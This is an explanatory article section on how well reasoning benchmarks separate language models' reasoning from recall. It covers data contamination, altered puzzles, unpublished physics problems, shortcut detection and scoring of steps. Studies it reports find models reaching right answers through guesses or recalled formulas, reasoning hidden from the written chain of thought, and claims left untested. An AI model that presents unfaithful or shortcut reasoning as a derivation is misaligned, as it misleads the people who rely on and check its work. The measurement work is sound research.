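The low scores may also be partly due to the 32 altered problems that have no solution. Models did especially badly on these, with o1 right 14% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 3%. But the scores imply that o1 solved only about 34% of the other altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1 about 28%.

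These results are strong evidence that the models often recited a familiar solution, but weaker evidence that they could not reason. People also fall for trick questions, and someone who knows the original puzzle may well skim the altered one and give the usual answer. Yan and colleagues report no human scores for comparison.

More recent, similar tests have found smaller losses. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the names in documents with fictitious ones and asked questions about the documents. When the replacement changed the correct answer, all nine models did worse. The significant losses were 5 to 7 points on arithmetic questions and 4 to 16 points on questions about time. When the answer stayed the same, only three models did significantly worse overall, which suggests that memories of the real answers interfered.

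Small models can still lose much more. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 75% to 41% when the problems contained a premise that contradicted what it had learned. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambled the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways. Open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, while most leading models were largely unaffected, though Claude refused many of the scrambled prompts. None of these tests repeats RoR-Bench with current models, so we can't tell how often the best ones would recite a solution to a subtly altered puzzle.

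### How contamination turns reasoning into recall

A model trained on the problem about the cars may recall the answer, and a model trained on thousands of similar problems may apply the usual method from memory. Nwadike and colleagues call the first case dataset contamination and the second task contamination. Either kind can make a reasoning question a test of recall for that model.

The effect on a score is largest for weak models. Suppose a model can work out a fraction *R* of an exam's reasoning questions and remembers the answers to a random fraction *c*. Its score on them will be

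*c* + (1 − *c*)*R*

If two models each remember 13.8% of the answers, one that can work out 40% of the questions will score 48% and one that can work out 90% will score 91%. Contamination therefore also narrows the gap between their scores.

The 13.8% figure comes from an audit of MMLU. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) took nine questions from each of the 57 subjects and searched the web for the start of each question. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact text of the correct answer.

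The contamination rate was 18.1% in science and technology, 12.7% in professional subjects, 12.1% in the social sciences and 10.3% in the humanities. It varied much more between individual subjects. In philosophy, six of the nine questions were contaminated, accounting for half of the contaminated questions across all 13 humanities subjects. But with only nine questions, the true rate for philosophy could be anywhere from about 35% to 88%.

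Searching for a question online can't prove whether a model trained on it, so the 13.8% is best read as the share of questions whose answers are easy to find on the web. Reddy and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 points, but they got this by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed factor of 0.4, not by comparing the models' scores on contaminated and clean questions.

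Their other two experiments tested six models directly, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. In one, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% when it paraphrased them, and to 54.5% when it described the key people or things instead of naming them. Such descriptions can make a question harder, because the solver has to work out what they refer to. The 61.5% average also includes DeepSeek-R1's score of 29%, which is barely above guessing and so low that the scoring program probably misread many of its answers.

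In the other experiment, the models had to restore a missing word in a question or a missing wrong option. Reddy and Karmakar counted 72.5% of the questions as memorised based on the results. But many of these gaps are easy to fill without remembering the question. Most readers could complete "a lack of ___ proves something" in a question about fallacies. Restoring a wrong option word for word is better evidence of memorisation, and every model except DeepSeek-R1 did so for between 13% and 21% of the questions. A few of those options would also have been predictable, such as the next number in a series.

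### Problems with no published answer

The surest way to avoid contamination is to use problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The systems had to produce numerical answers that are hard to guess, without multiple-choice options. They could write and run programs, and attempted the problems both with and without web search.

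| System | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of less than $3 each. No other system solved the remaining problem either, which asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the experts checked and found the mistakes in their own solutions. Faulty marking is a wider problem. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks and found broken evaluations and scores close to the maximum.

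One problem shows the difference between adapting a method and reciting it. The models had to find a quantity from black hole theory in a four-dimensional spacetime, and an earlier paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions. With web search, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the paper's five-dimensional formulas, which give the wrong answer in four dimensions. This is the same kind of mistake as dividing by the sum of the speeds when the cars are driving apart. GPT-6 Astra made the necessary changes and got the right answer.

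This result comes close to ruling out that the model remembered the answers, which an exam score can't do. Some of the experts had used AI tools on their own problems, so a few answers may have leaked, but that is unlikely to explain 49 correct answers out of 50. The result is good evidence that a leading model can carry out long, unfamiliar calculations. Each system attempted the problems only once in each condition. Allowing for chance, GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on problems like these is probably at least 90%.

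The problems also require a lot of recall. Many depend on detailed formulas from the research literature, and one uses notation that a person would have to look up in an earlier paper. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems without web search, so Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the literature. The test shows that the best models can combine knowledge and reasoning when there is no answer to remember, but it doesn't separate the two.

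Most of the problems involve extending a known technique to a new case. A physicist also has to decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations, and Chandra and colleagues think current systems still need human guidance for this.

### Right answers reached by shortcuts

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee a sound argument, even on very hard problems. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the strongest of 39 models scored above 95% on 75 quantum field theory problems, but that models sometimes reached the correct answer through reasoning that did not support it.

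*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics, physics and chemistry. It counts a correct solution as a shortcut if the solution replaces the step the problem was written to test with something like a guess or a search, and never properly establishes the answer. In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that the percentage matched. It did not check the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it had not shown that only the sulfate fitted.

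To find shortcuts, they had experts label 300 solutions and used some of the labels to refine the instructions for three model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The judges saw each problem and solution but not the official answer, and decided by majority vote whether the solution used a shortcut. No model judged its own work. The judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam.

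The table shows how some of the models did on the competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam combined. The last column counts only correct answers that the judges did not flag.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of correct answers flagged | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
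| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro overtake it when solutions that use shortcuts are excluded. Gemini had an advantage, however, because it couldn't judge its own solutions. Only two judges assessed them, and both had to agree before a solution counted as a shortcut.

Many of the shortcuts the judges found relied on recall. In physics, 66% involved producing a formula from memory or because it looked plausible, when the task was to derive it. In chemistry, 60% involved guessing an answer, often from memory, and checking that it was consistent with the data. A score on reasoning questions can therefore reflect a good deal of recall even when the questions are labelled correctly.

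The judges' verdicts are only a rough guide, since the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the solutions that experts considered sound. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds because the misses outnumbered the false alarms. But the researchers had deliberately filled the sample that the experts checked with suspicious solutions, and the experts found shortcuts in 35% of it. For a model that takes fewer shortcuts, false alarms could outnumber misses, making its true rate lower than the reported one.

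The definition of a shortcut is also debatable. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to make it. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried the primes near it until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the problem was supposed to test. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the matching product proves the answer is right. Many mathematicians would call this a sensible solution.

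To test whether models could manage without shortcuts, they also told the three judging models to solve problems rigorously or admit that they couldn't. Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. Correct answers without shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, which accounts for 3.4 of the 8.2 points lost. Most of the loss therefore came from shortcuts that the models couldn't replace with a proper derivation, but the instruction also led them to give up on some problems they could have solved. A milder instruction that allowed legitimate trial and error lowered accuracy by only 1.7 points and didn't reduce the number of sound solutions.

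The method does not work on recall questions, because remembering the answer is the right way to solve them. An early version of the detector flagged 75.5% of the solutions to a set of recall questions. Ren and colleagues advise against using it on subjects that rely on recall and recommend auditing mixed exams like Humanity's Last Exam one subject at a time. Anyone who wants to use it to separate reasoning from recall must first decide which questions require reasoning.

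### Scoring the steps

Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, partly because the answer alone can't show what went wrong. If only the answer is marked in the problem about the cars, a model that subtracts the speeds gets no marks, and neither does one that adds them correctly but makes a mistake in the division. Only the subtraction suggests that the model misunderstood the problem. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on recent physics research, similarly argues that a matching number isn't enough to show that the argument behind it is valid.

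They want evaluators to check that steps are valid, meaning that each follows from what came before, and faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Checking validity does not reliably find shortcuts. A model can try one value after another without making a mistake and still skip the derivation. When Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker on correct solutions, it found no errors in 15% of the shortcuts but reported errors in 53% of the sound solutions.

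Faithfulness is harder to check, because models can do some of their reasoning without writing it down. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), many leading models are more accurate when meaningless filler text comes before the answer.

A model may not have used the method it wrote down, which matters if the score is meant to predict how it will do on the next problem. Someone who only needs a correct argument can ignore this, because a valid proof establishes its result however the model found it.

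### Whether reasoning scores predict how models work

Scientific projects produce long records of a model's working, which researchers can compare with its scores on short questions. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, made this comparison for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The models worked on tasks in eight areas, such as running molecular simulations and identifying the ions in an unknown solution. For each area, the researchers also wrote knowledge questions about the facts the tasks required and reasoning questions about the inferences they required. They used item response theory to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning abilities separately.

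Reasoning ability was the best predictor of success on the tasks. It accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model could explain, compared with 1.5% for the software that connected the language model to its tools. This is only weak support for scoring reasoning separately, because the study covered just three language models and used only 20 to 25 reasoning questions in each area. With so few models, almost any trait that distinguishes the strongest from the weakest would predict success.

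The scores did not predict how the models worked. Ríos-García and colleagues labelled the steps in each record as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on. In 68% of the records, the model gathered evidence and then ignored it. In 53%, it made a claim it never tested, and in 71%, it never changed its mind. The more successful models recalled more relevant facts and carried out procedures more accurately, but they formed and tested hypotheses in much the same way as the others.

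This made success unreliable. When the task was to work out a molecule's structure or identify unknown ions, a model's chance of succeeding every time fell below 5% within four to six attempts.

Ríos-García and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that the models don't adapt their reasoning to the task, since the models ignored evidence in 82% of the records for routine procedures but in 60% for tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the study, labelled the records, although its labels closely matched people's on a sample of 25. Because the records contain only what the models wrote, a model may sometimes have used evidence without mentioning it. All three models are older than the ones that did best on the unpublished physics problems, so newer models may handle evidence better.
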